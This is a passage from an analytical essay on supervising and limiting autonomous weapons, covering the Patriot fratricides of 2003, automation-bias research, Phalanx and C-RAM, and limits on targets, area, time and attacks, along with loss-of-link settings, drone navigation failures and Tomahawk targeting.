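The crew had time, and holding fire would have prevented the accident, but they had no information that could contradict the symbol on the screen. The accident was also a failure of limits. The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered many types from around the world, and the board thought they should have been much narrower, to match what Iraq was known to have. If narrower criteria had excluded the Tornado's descent, the crew would not have seen the false symbol.

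The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, gave figures that help explain why trusting the symbol was so dangerous. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the campaign, while Patriot crews engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles. Suppose the system mistook just one friendly flight in 20,000 for a missile. It would be right about 99.995 percent of flights, and a crew could watch it for weeks without seeing a mistake. Yet it would produce two false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so nearly one alarm in five would be false. (Patriot's actual record was two friendly aircraft in 11 engagements.)

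### The Hornet

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders tried to add a human check by having batteries keep their launchers on standby (Hawley, *Patriot Wars*, 2017). The system could stay in automatic mode, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready".

On 2 April the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Investigators later attributed the false track to electromagnetic interference. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare for a shot. But the batteries under him were in automatic mode, which he either did not know or had forgotten, so the first available launcher fired. Hawley thinks the interceptor's seeker looked for the missile, found nothing and locked on to a nearby US Navy F/A-18 Hornet. The interceptor killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

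Central Command's official summary was different. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), it said that a battery mistook the Hornet itself for a missile, the command centre accepted this, and a second battery then made the same mistake. Each unit's report made the others more confident, and the centre ordered two missiles launched. The summary did not explain how so many operators could confuse a jet with a much faster missile. Hawley's false track would at least partly explain this.

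The two accounts also differ on discipline. Hawley says an army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director because there had been enough evidence to abort the missile in flight. Central Command's spokeswoman said no disciplinary action was warranted. Both statements can be true, since superiors can reject a board's recommendation.

According to Hawley, a person had to act before the weapon could fire, but this safeguard failed because that person did not know what the action would do. Central Command's account is that several people checked the track and their agreement made matters worse.

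The air force then took away the batteries' authority to fire without its specific approval, even in self-defence. The batteries did not fire again in the campaign, so they shot down no more friendly aircraft. But ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for a battery to request approval, so Hawley thinks the order effectively took Patriot out of the fight, although by luck there were no more missiles to stop.

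### Why the crews trusted the machine

Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked with Patriot since the late 1970s and was not surprised by the shootdowns. A contractor's engineer had told him that the logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an early American defence against nuclear missiles. Safeguard was designed for use at the edge of space in a nuclear war, when a high risk of mistakes was acceptable. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft also fly and tracks are harder to classify. Its automatic mode was still mostly all or nothing, with few points at which an operator could influence an engagement.

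The army first advised Patriot crews not to use automatic mode, but the 1991 Gulf War changed attitudes. The U.S. Department of Defense's *False Alarms and False Targets* records that computers directed the batteries' responses early in the air war, and that soldiers had no part in decisions to fire until units switched to a manual mode. Stray signals from friendly radar aircraft, jamming pods and airport radars were already causing trouble. Even so, Hawley writes, the army was very pleased with Patriot after the war. It went on to rely on automatic operation while cutting its crews' training and experience.

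In a 1992 paper, Hawley warned where this would lead. Twelve years later, a specialist from the army's investigation told him that he had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in Iraq. Hawley had been called in after the head of the air-defence school, Major General Michael Vane, asked how to keep a crew vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Vane also worried, according to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone*, that crews seemed not to take in what was on their displays.

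Hawley concludes that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated. He also doubts whether any amount of training is adequate. Supervisors have to stay alert through long periods when nothing happens and maintain a broad enough understanding of the situation to intervene well when something does, and he thinks people are very bad at both.

The army later added oversight to firing decisions and began teaching crews to question the system's classifications, using scenarios like those of 2003. Scharre wrote in 2016 that the problems behind the shootdowns had been corrected. But a year later Hawley wrote that similar incidents still occurred in operational tests when events did not go as planned, and that the army still moved people to new jobs before they became truly proficient.

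### Experiments on trust and attention

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it properly. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested for it among 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, and could change their answers after receiving advice from a person or an AI system. Those who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. People with a little knowledge were the most prone to over-reliance, which levelled off among those who knew the most. The participants were members of the public answering a survey, so the size of the effect may be different for a trained crew. The pattern is still a reason to worry about short courses that give operators just enough familiarity to feel confident.

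*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports a laboratory experiment on what people do when a computer's advice is wrong or missing. In the experiment, 80 students carried out simulated flying tasks. All of them had gauges that were always correct, and some also had a computer that flagged events and recommended actions. When the computer failed to flag an event, the students who had it caught the event 59 percent of the time, against 97 percent for students without it. When the computer recommended something that the gauges contradicted, students followed the recommendation about 65 percent of the time.

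A machine's reliability can make its failures harder to notice. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) studied people who had to fly a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while an automatic system looked after the engines. Participants noticed about 33 percent of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about 82 percent when it varied between good and bad periods. When watching the engines was their only job, they noticed nearly all the failures.

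Boredom can weaken supervision even when there is no automation to trust. In the 1940s, Norman Mackworth asked volunteers to watch a pointer move round a blank clock face and report the rare occasions when it jumped twice the usual distance. They missed about 16 percent of the double jumps in the first half hour and over a quarter after that.

None of these people were supervising a real weapon, and fear of killing someone might sharpen attention, but Hawley found much the same faults in Patriot crews, who had that motive. Training does not fully solve the problem. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* notes that poor interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained users such as pilots. The experiments suggest giving supervisors few other duties and short shifts, and regularly letting them see the machine fail in exercises, because a crew that has only seen it succeed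 will not expect it to be wrong.

### How much a gun can fire before someone stops it

Even an alert supervisor needs time to react, and may have very little. One example is Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that defends warships against missiles at close range. In automatic mode, it finds, tracks and fires at targets by itself while the crew watches.

The gun fires about 4,500 rounds a minute, or 75 a second, and its magazine holds about 1,550, so continuous fire would empty it in roughly 21 seconds. If a supervisor took 5 seconds to stop it, the gun would fire 375 rounds. If the supervisor took 10 seconds, it would fire 750, nearly half the magazine. After 25 seconds, the magazine would already be empty.

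Phalanx fires in bursts, so it would take longer than 21 seconds to run out. Suppose each burst lasts two seconds and a new one starts every ten. The gun would fire 150 rounds per burst and empty its magazine in about a minute and a half. A supervisor who took 10 seconds to react would stop it after one burst, or perhaps as the second began. Most of the ammunition would be left unfired, but the supervisor would be too late to protect anyone in the path of the first burst.

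On 10 October 1989, during a gunnery exercise off the east coast of the United States, the Phalanx gun on the USS El Paso hit a target drone. As the drone fell towards the sea, the gun still treated it as a threat and fired again. Some of the rounds struck the bridge of another American ship, the USS Iwo Jima, killing an officer and injuring a petty officer. El Paso's crew could have switched the gun off at any time, but they would have had to realise within moments that it was about to fire again and that a ship was behind the target. A block on firing in the direction of Iwo Jima would have protected the ship however slowly the crew reacted.

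The army's C-RAM, which protects bases from rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds, uses a land-based version of the same gun. It includes such a block. According to Scharre, it tracks friendly aircraft and automatically creates a no-fire zone around each one. An operator must also approve each target. The operator, who doesn't aim the gun, checks that the target really is a rocket or mortar round and that no friendly aircraft are in the way, then presses a button.

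The main advantage of requiring approval is that C-RAM does not start firing if the operator is slow or confused, whereas an automatic Phalanx keeps firing until someone acts. However, a slow operator may let a mortar round hit the base. Approval also has the weakness that killed the Tornado's crew, because an operator who always presses the button adds only delay. C-RAM reduces that danger by giving the operator a narrow question to answer and by not relying on the operator alone to protect aircraft.

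On crewed ships and bases, people can also disable the weapon by hand as a last resort. Reaching a gun mount and disconnecting it takes more than a few seconds, so this can't prevent the first bursts, but it can end a failure that might otherwise last for hours. This isn't possible with a loitering munition 200 kilometres away.

### Failures that nobody foresaw

Supervision can fail in many ways, but the main argument for it is that people can recognise problems that nobody thought of in advance. If a weapon mistakes a church for a radar site, a limit on ammunition caps the harm, but only someone who sees the church can recognise the mistake.

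People can also respond when circumstances change, such as when friendly troops enter the area or the enemy surrenders, even if the weapon is working perfectly. Scharre therefore describes the human as a "fail-safe" who can stop an attack that was correct when it began. The Patriot operators of 2003 intervened only after the first errors, but their intervention still mattered because batteries had repeatedly "fired" on friendly aircraft in training.

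That argument is strongest for a weapon that can attack many times. It is weaker for one with a single warhead, unless the supervisor can redirect it before impact, as the F-15E's crew did.

### Is the supervisor only a formality?

ARI argues that on-the-loop supervision seems sound in theory but becomes rubber-stamping in combat, because operators trust the machine and have too little time to check its decisions. It draws on Bode and Watts (2021), who warn in *Meaning-less Human Control* that decades of using air defence systems have made it normal for operators merely to approve what a machine proposes. Their cases include the Patriot shootdowns and three airliners destroyed by air defences.

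ARI proposes a law requiring at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the rule if they notified Congress, and urgent defensive systems would be exempt. According to the report, people need at least about three seconds to form even a basic picture of a situation, and they gain little after about seven. Its evidence includes a laboratory study of drivers in automated cars.

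The evidence from Patriot supports the general criticism but not the five-second rule. ARI says that the crew who shot down the Tornado had less than ten seconds between detection and impact. The British inquiry, which had the crew's witness statements and the aircraft's data recorder, says they had about a minute to decide. If the inquiry is right, they had about twelve times the proposed minimum and still fired. Five more seconds would not have fixed the Tornado's faulty transponder or the battery's missing data link. The exemption for urgent defence could also cover both Patriot and Phalanx. ARI does acknowledge that time alone is not enough, and it also calls for better training and displays.

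ARI treats the loss of the Hornet as another example of ratification. If Hawley's version is correct, that is a misreading, because the tactical director did not know he was approving a shot. A minimum delay before firing might have helped him notice, but a display that clearly showed the effect of "ready" would have been a more direct fix.

Others who studied the same accidents wanted to improve supervision rather than give up on it. The Defense Science Board judged that largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but was poorly suited to skies full of friendly aircraft, and it called for more operator control. It also wanted safe corridors for returning aircraft, which limit where the weapon may fire. Hawley wants crews to learn from difficult cases when to trust the system and when to check it more closely. He also warns that if many missiles arrive at once, operators who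 insist on checking each one could be overwhelmed, and a ship or city could be hit as a result.

These replies show that supervision can be better than it was in 2003, but not that it can be reliable for a weapon that acts within seconds. Hawley himself calls expecting such reliability unreasonable in many respects. A military that cites a human supervisor as a safeguard should have to show that its crews catch faults in exercises where they don't know one is coming.

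### When supervision adds protection

Those exercises can also provide the most important measurement, the delay between the first visible sign of a fault and the moment the weapon stops.

Supervision can prevent the first wrong attack only if this delay is shorter than the warning the supervisor gets. If the delay is longer, supervision can prevent only later attacks, and only while the weapon has ammunition left. The limits are the only protection against attacks that supervision cannot prevent.

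The table applies this to a supervisor with a delay of 10 seconds.

| Weapon | Warning before the first wrong attack | What the supervisor can prevent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Steered weapon over Kosovo | 12 seconds, from a clear picture to impact | The whole attack, with 2 seconds to spare |
| Patriot and the Tornado | About a minute, but nothing on the screen contradicted the symbol | Nothing, unless other information arrives |
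| Phalanx firing continuously by mistake | Perhaps none before the gun fires | Roughly the second half of the magazine |
| Harpy loitering munition | None, because it has no link | Nothing |

Planners are most likely to misread the Patriot row. On timing alone, the crew should have been able to save the Tornado six times over. But the delay starts only when the supervisor can see a sign of the fault, and if the only display repeats the weapon's own mistake, that sign may not appear until after the attack. A camera, a separate radar or a voice link to someone who knows where friendly aircraft are can provide it earlier. Without one of these, the safe assumption is that nobody will intervene, so the limits on targets, area, time and ammunition should be tight enough to make the worst outcome acceptable.

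## Choosing the limits: targets, area, time and number of attacks

After the 1991 Gulf War, the American military developed a small flying munition called LOCAAS to hunt mobile missile launchers that fired and then drove off to hide. Work (2021), a former deputy secretary of defense, writes in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* that it could fly up to 70 miles, search 62 square miles and destroy anything there that matched its list of approved targets. It passed its tests, but the Pentagon never put it into service because its leaders thought the risk of unintended engagements was too high, especially on longer missions or over larger areas. A data link would have let someone supervise the munition, but it would also have raised the cost and created new weaknesses.

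LOCAAS had limits on its targets, area and flying time, but its critics inside the Pentagon doubted that those limits were tight enough for a weapon nobody would be watching.

Boulanin and colleagues sort the ways a military can control an autonomous weapon into three groups. Controls on the weapon's parameters restrict what it may attack, where, for how long and with what effect. Controls on the environment change the place where the weapon operates, for example by keeping civilians out. Controls through human–machine interaction let people supervise the weapon and intervene.

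Designers, planners and operators each set some of these limits. Boulanin and colleagues want designers to build weapons whose users can tighten the limits for a particular attack, because a designer can't know what will be in the area that day.

### What the weapon may attack

Designers write a target profile, which describes a type of target by properties a sensor can measure, such as heat, weight, speed, radio emissions or shape. Operators may choose among the weapon's profiles. The weapon's software compares the profile with each object the seeker detects, and the weapon attacks an object only if it matches.

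A narrow profile protects anything that doesn't resemble the target. Boulanin and colleagues are less worried about a weapon that attacks only tanks than about one that attacks types of vehicle that civilians also drive. But even a narrow profile has a basic weakness, because it describes physical properties, while the law often protects people and objects because of what they are doing. A truck can look the same whether it is carrying shells or refugees, and a soldier who has just surrendered gives off as much heat as one who hasn't.

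For this reason, they think weapons that target people are likely to need supervision in all circumstances. For weapons that target objects, limits on the weapon and control of the environment might be enough without supervision, but only in some narrow situations.

Planners can also give the weapon a no-strike list of places such as schools and hospitals. The list protects only places that somebody has mapped, so it won't include a clinic that moved into a warehouse last week.

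The military disadvantage of a narrow profile is that the weapon will not attack real targets that differ slightly from it. An enemy who learns what the profile contains can disguise vehicles or change how a radar transmits. Designers may respond by widening the profile, which again increases the risk to people who are not targets.

### Where it may search, and for how long

Operators usually set the area for each mission. One example is the British missile Brimstone, which aircraft fire at armoured vehicles. In one mode, it searches a pre-programmed "kill box" for vehicles, according to CSIS, a Washington think tank. A briefing published by the Precision Strike Association (2006) lists the settings: the target's position, where to start and stop searching, the distance at which the missile destroys itself, and the mode of attack.

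Where Brimstone starts searching matters because the missile may have to fly over friendly troops first. According to Army Technology, a trade publication, the missile can pass over them without searching, and operators can set it to accept targets only inside a specified area.

A limit on area protects everyone outside it, as long as the weapon's estimate of its own position is right. But a moving target may leave the area before the weapon arrives. The TASM, an American anti-ship missile of the 1980s, therefore searched the whole area that the ship could have reached at full speed since launch. For a ship that can travel at 50 kilometres an hour, that area is a circle of about 80 square kilometres after six minutes and about 2,000 after half an hour. The area grows with the square of the delay, so a faster missile or a more recent sighting allows a much tighter limit.

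In *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making*, a checklist of 565 questions from the research organisation CNA, Stumborg, Roh and Rosen (2021) ask whether a weapon may still attack a target that people verified inside the permitted area but that has since left it. They also ask whether a commander can divide a large area into smaller ones with fairly uniform conditions and assign a separately programmed weapon to each. A planner could then use a broad profile over open desert and a narrow one near a road.

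Operators can set how long a weapon operates with a timer, while designers set an upper limit through the amount of fuel or battery power. A short duration protects people who arrive, and soldiers who surrender, after the planners last checked. Boulanin and colleagues say that a weapon that operates for a long time needs other limits to be tighter, such as a narrower target profile or a smaller area. Stumborg and colleagues suggest giving the choice of target an expiry time, after which someone has to select and verify a new target.

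A patient enemy may be able to outlast a weapon with a short time limit. For example, whenever a radar crew suspects an attack, it may only have to keep its radar off until the munition runs out of time.

Planners also have to decide what the weapon does when its mission ends. Depending on its design, it can switch off, return to a safe place or destroy itself, as international rules require of some mines. Each option carries some risk. A munition that destroys itself still drops debris, and one that only switches off may leave an unexploded warhead on the ground.

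### How many attacks, and how much force

Designers decide how many missiles a weapon can carry. Operators can load fewer, or set a human circuit breaker so that the weapon pauses for approval after a certain number of attacks. Either way, the weapon may reach its limit while real targets remain.

A limit of one attack per munition can mislead people who forget how many munitions there are. A programme summary on the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) website gives a design goal of 16 LOCAAS munitions on each fighter aircraft. CSIS says an aircraft can carry 12 or more Brimstones. The planner therefore needs a limit for the whole launch as well as for each weapon.

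The force of each attack depends mainly on the warhead, which designers choose, although operators can pick a different weapon. A small warhead, such as Brimstone's 6.3-kilogram one, spares people near the target, but it may do little to protect the people inside a bus that the weapon has mistaken for an armoured vehicle. It may also fail to destroy a large target. If planners then send four small missiles instead of one big one, they reduce the force of each attack but increase the number of attacks.

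### Emptying the area

Commanders can also reduce the number of things a weapon could hit by mistake. At sea and in the air, they can declare an exclusion zone and enforce it against civilian ships and aircraft. On land, they can use fences, warning signs or spoken warnings. Militaries already take such measures with sea mines, anti-vehicle mines and automatic air defences.

Some weapons operate in an almost empty environment. In 1979 the US Navy introduced CAPTOR, a mine anchored in deep water that released a torpedo when it detected a hostile submarine. Work considers the risk of an unintended engagement extremely low. There were no civilian objects underwater, the mine ignored ships on the surface, and friendly submarines knew where the minefields were. Nobody had to watch it. A long active period mattered much less than it would for a weapon searching a busy road, because there was so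 little the mine could hit by mistake.

Announcing an exclusion zone reveals to the enemy roughly where the weapon is, and enforcing the zone takes ships, aircraft or soldiers. It is also hard to set up in a town, where people may be unable or unwilling to leave. Boulanin and colleagues add that declaring a zone does not relieve commanders of their legal duty to consider who might still be in it.

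### Limits that physics keeps and limits that software keeps

Most kinds of limit have a physical version and a software version.

| Limit | Physical version | Software version | What could defeat the software version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Targets | A seeker that can detect only one kind of signal | A list of target profiles | A corrupted list, or a harmless object that fits a profile |
| Area | An anchor, or a short range | A boundary on a digital map | A false position |
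| Time | Fuel or battery power | A timer | A clock error or a frozen computer |
| Number of attacks | The number of missiles on board | A counter, or a pause for approval | A bug or a hack |
| Force | The size of the warhead | A choice of attack mode | A wrong setting |

A software limit works only if the program is running properly, nobody has tampered with it, and its inputs are correct. A map boundary, for example, depends on the weapon's estimate of its own position. A physical limit doesn't depend on these conditions. The fuel supply limits how long a weapon can fly even if its clock is wrong, and a drone carrying two missiles can't fire more than two even if an enemy takes control of it.

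The limits set by a drone's fuel and ammunition matter most when one fault disables several other protections at once. If the drone's computer handles the boundary, the timer, the attack counter and the stop command, a single failure could remove all four and leave only the fuel and ammunition as limits. Engineers can put the timer on a separate circuit with its own battery, which makes it less likely to fail along with the main computer, but they must still design and test it.

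Physical limits are usually crude, however. A limited fuel supply restricts how long a weapon can fly, but it can't keep the weapon away from a village within range. It may also allow much more searching than the mission needs. According to Work, LOCAAS could search a larger area when its target was close, because it had used less fuel to get there. The fuel limit was therefore loosest on short trips, which might be the ones nearest to friendly troops.

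Operators can sometimes tighten a physical limit by loading two missiles instead of eight or launching from further away. Planners can then use software for fine control and base their worst-case estimate on the physical limits. If that worst case is unacceptable even though the software limits look safe, the mission's safety depends on the software never failing.

### How much a shorter search helps

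An example with invented numbers illustrates the effect of a time limit. A munition with one warhead flies over the sea at 200 kilometres an hour and scans a strip 10 kilometres wide, so it searches 2,000 square kilometres an hour. The area has one civilian vessel per 500 square kilometres. Each time the munition encounters a civilian vessel, its software has a 1 percent chance of mistaking it for a target.

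expected mistakes = width × speed × time × vessels per square kilometre × chance of mistaking each one

In 2.5 hours, the munition searches 5,000 square kilometres and encounters about 10 civilian vessels, which gives 0.1 expected wrong strikes. In six minutes, it searches 200 square kilometres and encounters about 0.4 vessels, which gives 0.004 expected wrong strikes, or one twenty-fifth as many. With 1,000 munitions on each kind of mission, the long searches would lead to roughly 100 wrong strikes and the short ones to four.

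The 1 percent rate matters most and is probably the hardest number to know. It might come from trials in calm water with good visibility, while the real mission is in rain among boats of a type the testers never used. The table shows what happens if the rate is wrong. It assumes that vessels are scattered at random and that the munition finds no real target, and it accounts for the munition having only one warhead.

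| Chance of mistaking each vessel | Chance of a wrong strike in 2.5 hours | Chance of a wrong strike in 6 minutes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 percent | About 10 percent | About 0.4 percent |
| 10 percent | About 63 percent | About 4 percent |
| 100 percent | Almost certain | About 33 percent |

Even if the seeker mistakes every vessel for a target, the short search ends without a wrong strike two times out of three, because the munition is unlikely to encounter a vessel. A time limit therefore offers some protection even when the seeker is much less accurate than estimated.

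The result also depends on the assumption that the vessels are spread evenly. Real boats gather in harbours, shipping lanes and fishing grounds. If the six-minute search crossed a fishing ground with 100 times the average density, the munition would encounter about 40 boats, and even at the 1 percent error rate the chance of a wrong strike would be 33 percent, which is higher than for a 2.5-hour search over open sea. A planner who shortens the search without checking where the boats are may therefore make the mission more dangerous.

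The calculation also counts each encounter as a new chance of error. If the munition circles back over the same boats, it may have several chances to mistake each one for a target. But it may also find a real target early and explode there, which ends the search and the risk of a mistaken attack.

### What the weapon should do when it loses contact

Planners must also choose a supervised weapon's loss-of-link behaviour, which is what it does if it loses contact with its operator. Scharre distinguishes three options for an armed drone.

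A fail-safe drone attacks only targets that people have already approved. If it is attacked, it may respond only with jamming or other non-lethal measures.

A fail-dangerous drone is under the same restriction when it attacks, but it may also use limited lethal force to defend itself.

When its link goes down, a fail-deadly drone may attack targets that nobody has approved, as well as defend itself, so in practice it becomes a fully autonomous weapon. The Ukrainian drones that can choose their own targets under jamming come close to this.

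A "fail-safe" drone that loses contact may still carry out an attack that someone approved an hour earlier, even if civilians have since arrived, and nobody can call it off. An expiry time on the approval would help, as would a rule that the drone returns home if it hasn't regained contact within a set number of minutes.

The enemy can also influence the outcome by jamming. Jamming a fail-safe drone protects every target that people haven't already approved. This gives the enemy a strong reason to jam, and it is the main military argument for a fail-deadly setting. But if the drone is fail-deadly, the enemy can choose when it loses its supervisor, perhaps while it is flying over a crowded road.

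Scharre accepts that a fail-deadly setting may sometimes carry less risk overall for one's own forces, but he doubts that militaries need fully autonomous attack drones very often. Jamming rarely removes all communication, and capable militaries can use short-range, low-bandwidth links that resist it, so a person in a nearby aircraft could still approve each target. This is plausible for a drone that sends a picture and waits for a yes or no, but such links won't help if the drone is hundreds of kilometres from the nearest friendly aircraft or its side doesn't have them.

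He is more sympathetic to limited self-defence, which might stop an enemy from shooting down every drone that loses contact. This could be reasonable during a war. Before a war, however, a drone that drifts over a border and fires at the aircraft sent to intercept it could start the fighting, which is usually worse than losing a drone with no one aboard.

Scharre thinks it would be strange to cut the link deliberately to keep hackers out. Malware can still get in during maintenance, for instance on a USB stick, and the operators would have given up their own means of stopping the weapon.

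A drone doesn't need to behave the same way for the whole flight. Stumborg and colleagues ask whether a weapon's permitted autonomy can change with its location or its distance from an operator. A planner could make a drone fail-safe near a border or a town and allow self-defence only over open sea. This is a sensible compromise, but it depends on accurate positioning, and an enemy who can jam the control link may also be able to interfere with satellite navigation.

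### How sensible limits go wrong

A limit can work as planned and still be wrong because conditions have changed since it was set. Planners may choose an area at noon because it is empty, and a column of refugees may enter it an hour later. Stumborg and colleagues suggest that a weapon could compare conditions just before an attack with those its planners assumed, and abort if they differ. This check depends on the weapon's sensors, which might detect extra vehicles on a road but won't detect that the two sides agreed a ceasefire ten minutes ago.

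Position errors have sent drones into the Baltic states. Early on 25 March 2026, a Ukrainian drone hit the chimney of the Auvere power station in Estonia, but nobody was hurt. Military Times' *Ukrainian drones hit all three Baltic States* (2026) reports that Ukraine was attacking the Russian port of Ust-Luga, less than 50 kilometres away, that night. Other drones came down in Latvia and Lithuania within about 48 hours. Officials and analysts suspected that Russian jamming and false satellite signals had diverted them. Distance may have contributed too, since some targets were up to 1,000 kilometres from Ukraine. Over that distance, an uncorrected heading error of one degree puts a drone about 17 kilometres off course.

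Ukrainian drones kept entering Estonian airspace. By December, Estonia's defence minister had counted 39 entries on 12 days, and six drones had fallen on Estonian territory, according to Daily Baltic's *Ukrainian drones have entered Estonian airspace 39 times* (2026). On 19 May a Romanian fighter on NATO duty shot one down. Estonia's military told Reuters that Russia was heavily jamming and spoofing signals at the time, according to Japan Today's *Ukrainian drone shot down by NATO jet over Estonia*. Ukraine says Russia steers the drones there on purpose, but nobody has proved this publicly, and mistakes in setting the routes are another possible cause.

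These drones show how an area limit can fail, not how a weapon can pick the wrong target, because people had chosen their targets. A map boundary that relied on false satellite signals could place a drone inside Russia while it was over Estonia. The physical limits still held, because each drone could crash only once. But the political damage was much larger than the physical damage. *How Ukraine's strikes inside Russia became a headache for its NATO allies* (Kyiv Independent, 2026) reports that a drone crash near a Latvian oil storage site set off a crisis that ended with the prime minister announcing her resignation.

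Planners can reduce this risk by giving the weapon a second way to find its position, such as the map-matching that cruise missiles use, and by leaving a margin outside the boundary. If the navigation could be wrong by 20 kilometres, the boundary should be more than 20 kilometres from anything the weapon must not hit.

Limits can also loosen gradually. Everyone involved notices when a munition runs out of time just before it finds a launcher, but usually nobody knows when a time limit has prevented a wrong strike. Commanders therefore hear far more reasons to extend a limit than to keep it. Ten extensions of 20 percent each would lengthen a six-minute search to about 37 minutes.

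Official doctrine can also add to the pressure to loosen limits. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV, describes American targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April 2026 without announcing it. According to the doctrine, the speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The doctrine describes a possible future, so it isn't evidence that anyone has loosened the limits on a particular weapon, but it may make it harder for an officer who wants to keep a tight limit to argue against speed.

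Stumborg and colleagues ask whether a commander gets a warning if higher authority has overridden a weapon's disabling switch. Without that warning, the commander could plan a mission around a limit that no longer exists.

The hardest failure to spot is a set of limits that are each reasonable alone but unsafe together. One team might accept a broad target profile because the weapon will search only open sea. Another might move the search area closer to the coast because the search will last only six minutes. Each team relied on a limit that someone else had set, and the weapon ends up searching among fishing boats with a broad target profile.

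The number of weapons can cause a similar problem. In the invented example, 25 munitions that each search for six minutes cover the same total area as one that searches for 2.5 hours. With a 1 percent error rate, both plans lead to roughly 0.1 wrong strikes. But if a common failure makes the seekers mistake every vessel for a target, the single munition can make only one wrong strike, while the 25 would make about eight if they all flew at once. Each short mission would look safe if approved separately, so someone has to approve the combination, including the total number of weapons in the air.

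### Do tight limits defeat the purpose of autonomy?

Militaries want autonomous weapons largely for when they don't know exactly where the target is and can't rely on a communications link. A tight limit on area seems to require the knowledge they lack. If planners knew where a launcher was, they could send an ordinary missile.

The objection is partly right, and the search example shows why. Suppose there is one enemy ship for every ten civilian vessels, and the seeker recognises 80 percent of the enemy ships it encounters. A 2.5-hour search and a six-minute search then both produce eight correct strikes for every wrong one, because shortening the search reduces correct and wrong strikes by the same proportion. If the military makes up for the shorter searches by launching more munitions, it makes the same number of mistakes and spends more, although it can check the results between launches.

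A short search improves the ratio of correct to wrong strikes only if people use it where a target is especially likely. If recent intelligence gives a 50 percent chance that an enemy ship is inside a given 200 square kilometres, a six-minute search there produces about 100 correct strikes for every wrong one. Most of the benefit comes from the intelligence. A tight limit is valuable partly because it makes a weapon nearly useless to anyone who hasn't gathered that intelligence.

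Autonomy is still useful here because the planner knows which patch of sea to search but not where in it the ship is, and the munition can find the ship without a communications link. Work gives a more tightly limited example, an American bomb that releases 40 small submunitions over a group of armoured vehicles. Each one finds and attacks a vehicle by itself, typically within an area of about 1,500 by 500 feet and within seconds. Supervising them would take 40 operators. Work argues that a rule requiring constant supervision could push commanders towards unguided weapons, which might harm more civilians.

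Supervising larger weapons also takes many people. Boulanin and colleagues cite a formula by the robotics researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke, which says safe operation requires one person for each vehicle, one for each payload and one extra safety officer. For 20 drones with one payload each, that makes 41 people. A military that can't spare that many has a practical reason to prefer tight limits, because a smaller team may get tired and be unable to keep up.

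Work therefore wants supervision to be optional, depending on how far and how long a weapon may search. Boulanin and colleagues think that nearly every situation will need measures from all three groups. CAPTOR fits Work's view well, but it operated in an unusually empty environment against a very distinctive target. Boulanin and colleagues are more convincing about land, where civilians and soldiers use the same roads and often the same vehicles, because no practical limit on area or time would make the remaining mistakes rare enough to ignore.

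Some missions will still be impossible under acceptable limits. If a launcher could be anywhere in a large inhabited area, a short search will probably miss it, and a long one will pass over many trucks that the weapon could mistake for it. Planners can look for better intelligence, use a narrower target profile or find a way to supervise the search. If none of these works, they have to choose between the risk to the people in the trucks and the risk to whoever the launcher fires at next. The Pentagon decided against LOCAAS, so any launchers that only LOCAAS could have found would have survived.

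## Cruise missiles, homing missiles and torpedoes: limits in weapons long in service

The Pentagon rejected LOCAAS, but by then armed forces had been using other self-guided weapons without supervision for about half a century. Homing torpedoes came into use in 1943, followed by anti-ship missiles and cruise missiles. Most of these weapons have one warhead, travel for a limited time, and are launched towards a target that a person has already found. Their accidents give some idea of how much each of these limits helps.

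### A Tomahawk from planning to impact

The Tomahawk is the US Navy's main cruise missile for attacking targets on land. More than 140 of the navy's ships and submarines can launch it, according to CSIS.

Before an attack, intelligence staff establish what a building is and exactly where it stands, and commanders decide whether to destroy it. Scharre and Horowitz explain that commanders have no live picture to rely on just before impact, so they judge by the nature of the target and how likely an explosion there is to harm civilians. A barracks outside a town at three in the morning is an easier case than a telephone exchange in a shopping street.

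Planners then plot a route and load it into the missile. In flight, the missile estimates its position by measuring its own movements, but small errors build up. It can correct them using satellite signals. Over land, it can also measure the height of the ground by radar and compare it with a stored map, but this doesn't work over the sea, which is flat. Near the end of the flight, a camera photographs the ground, and software compares the pictures with stored images of the same scene.

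The missile explodes when it reaches the stored location. All these comparisons help it get there, but nothing on board can confirm that the location is still the right target. The camera would record the same roof even if families had moved into the barracks the day before.

If the software fails, the single warhead and the fuel supply still limit the harm, but the limit on location is weaker because a serious navigation failure could put the explosion anywhere within the missile's range. If a planner has entered the wrong building as the target, good navigation makes the missile more likely to hit it.

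### What a data link can correct

Crews could not intervene after launching an early Tomahawk. The Block IV version, which entered service in 2004 according to DOT&E, the Pentagon's weapons-testing office, has a link that lets people give it a new target in flight. Defense Industry Daily describes tests in which units watching a target send the missile fresh images for its scene-matching system. These updates let it hit moving targets in some circumstances, although standard procedure is to send them through fleet headquarters.

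If a missile has a communications link, operators can divert it when they learn that the target has moved, that another missile has already destroyed the target, or that civilians have arrived. A Tomahawk can't land, so planners need to have a safe place ready for it to come down if operators call off the attack.

As with any supervision, though, somebody has to find out in time that something is wrong. At 800 kilometres an hour, a missile covers about 13 kilometres a minute. If it takes five minutes to report a change, get a decision and send the order through headquarters, the order will arrive too late to save people who walk into the building when the missile is 60 kilometres away, even if someone sees them arrive. An enemy may also jam the link.

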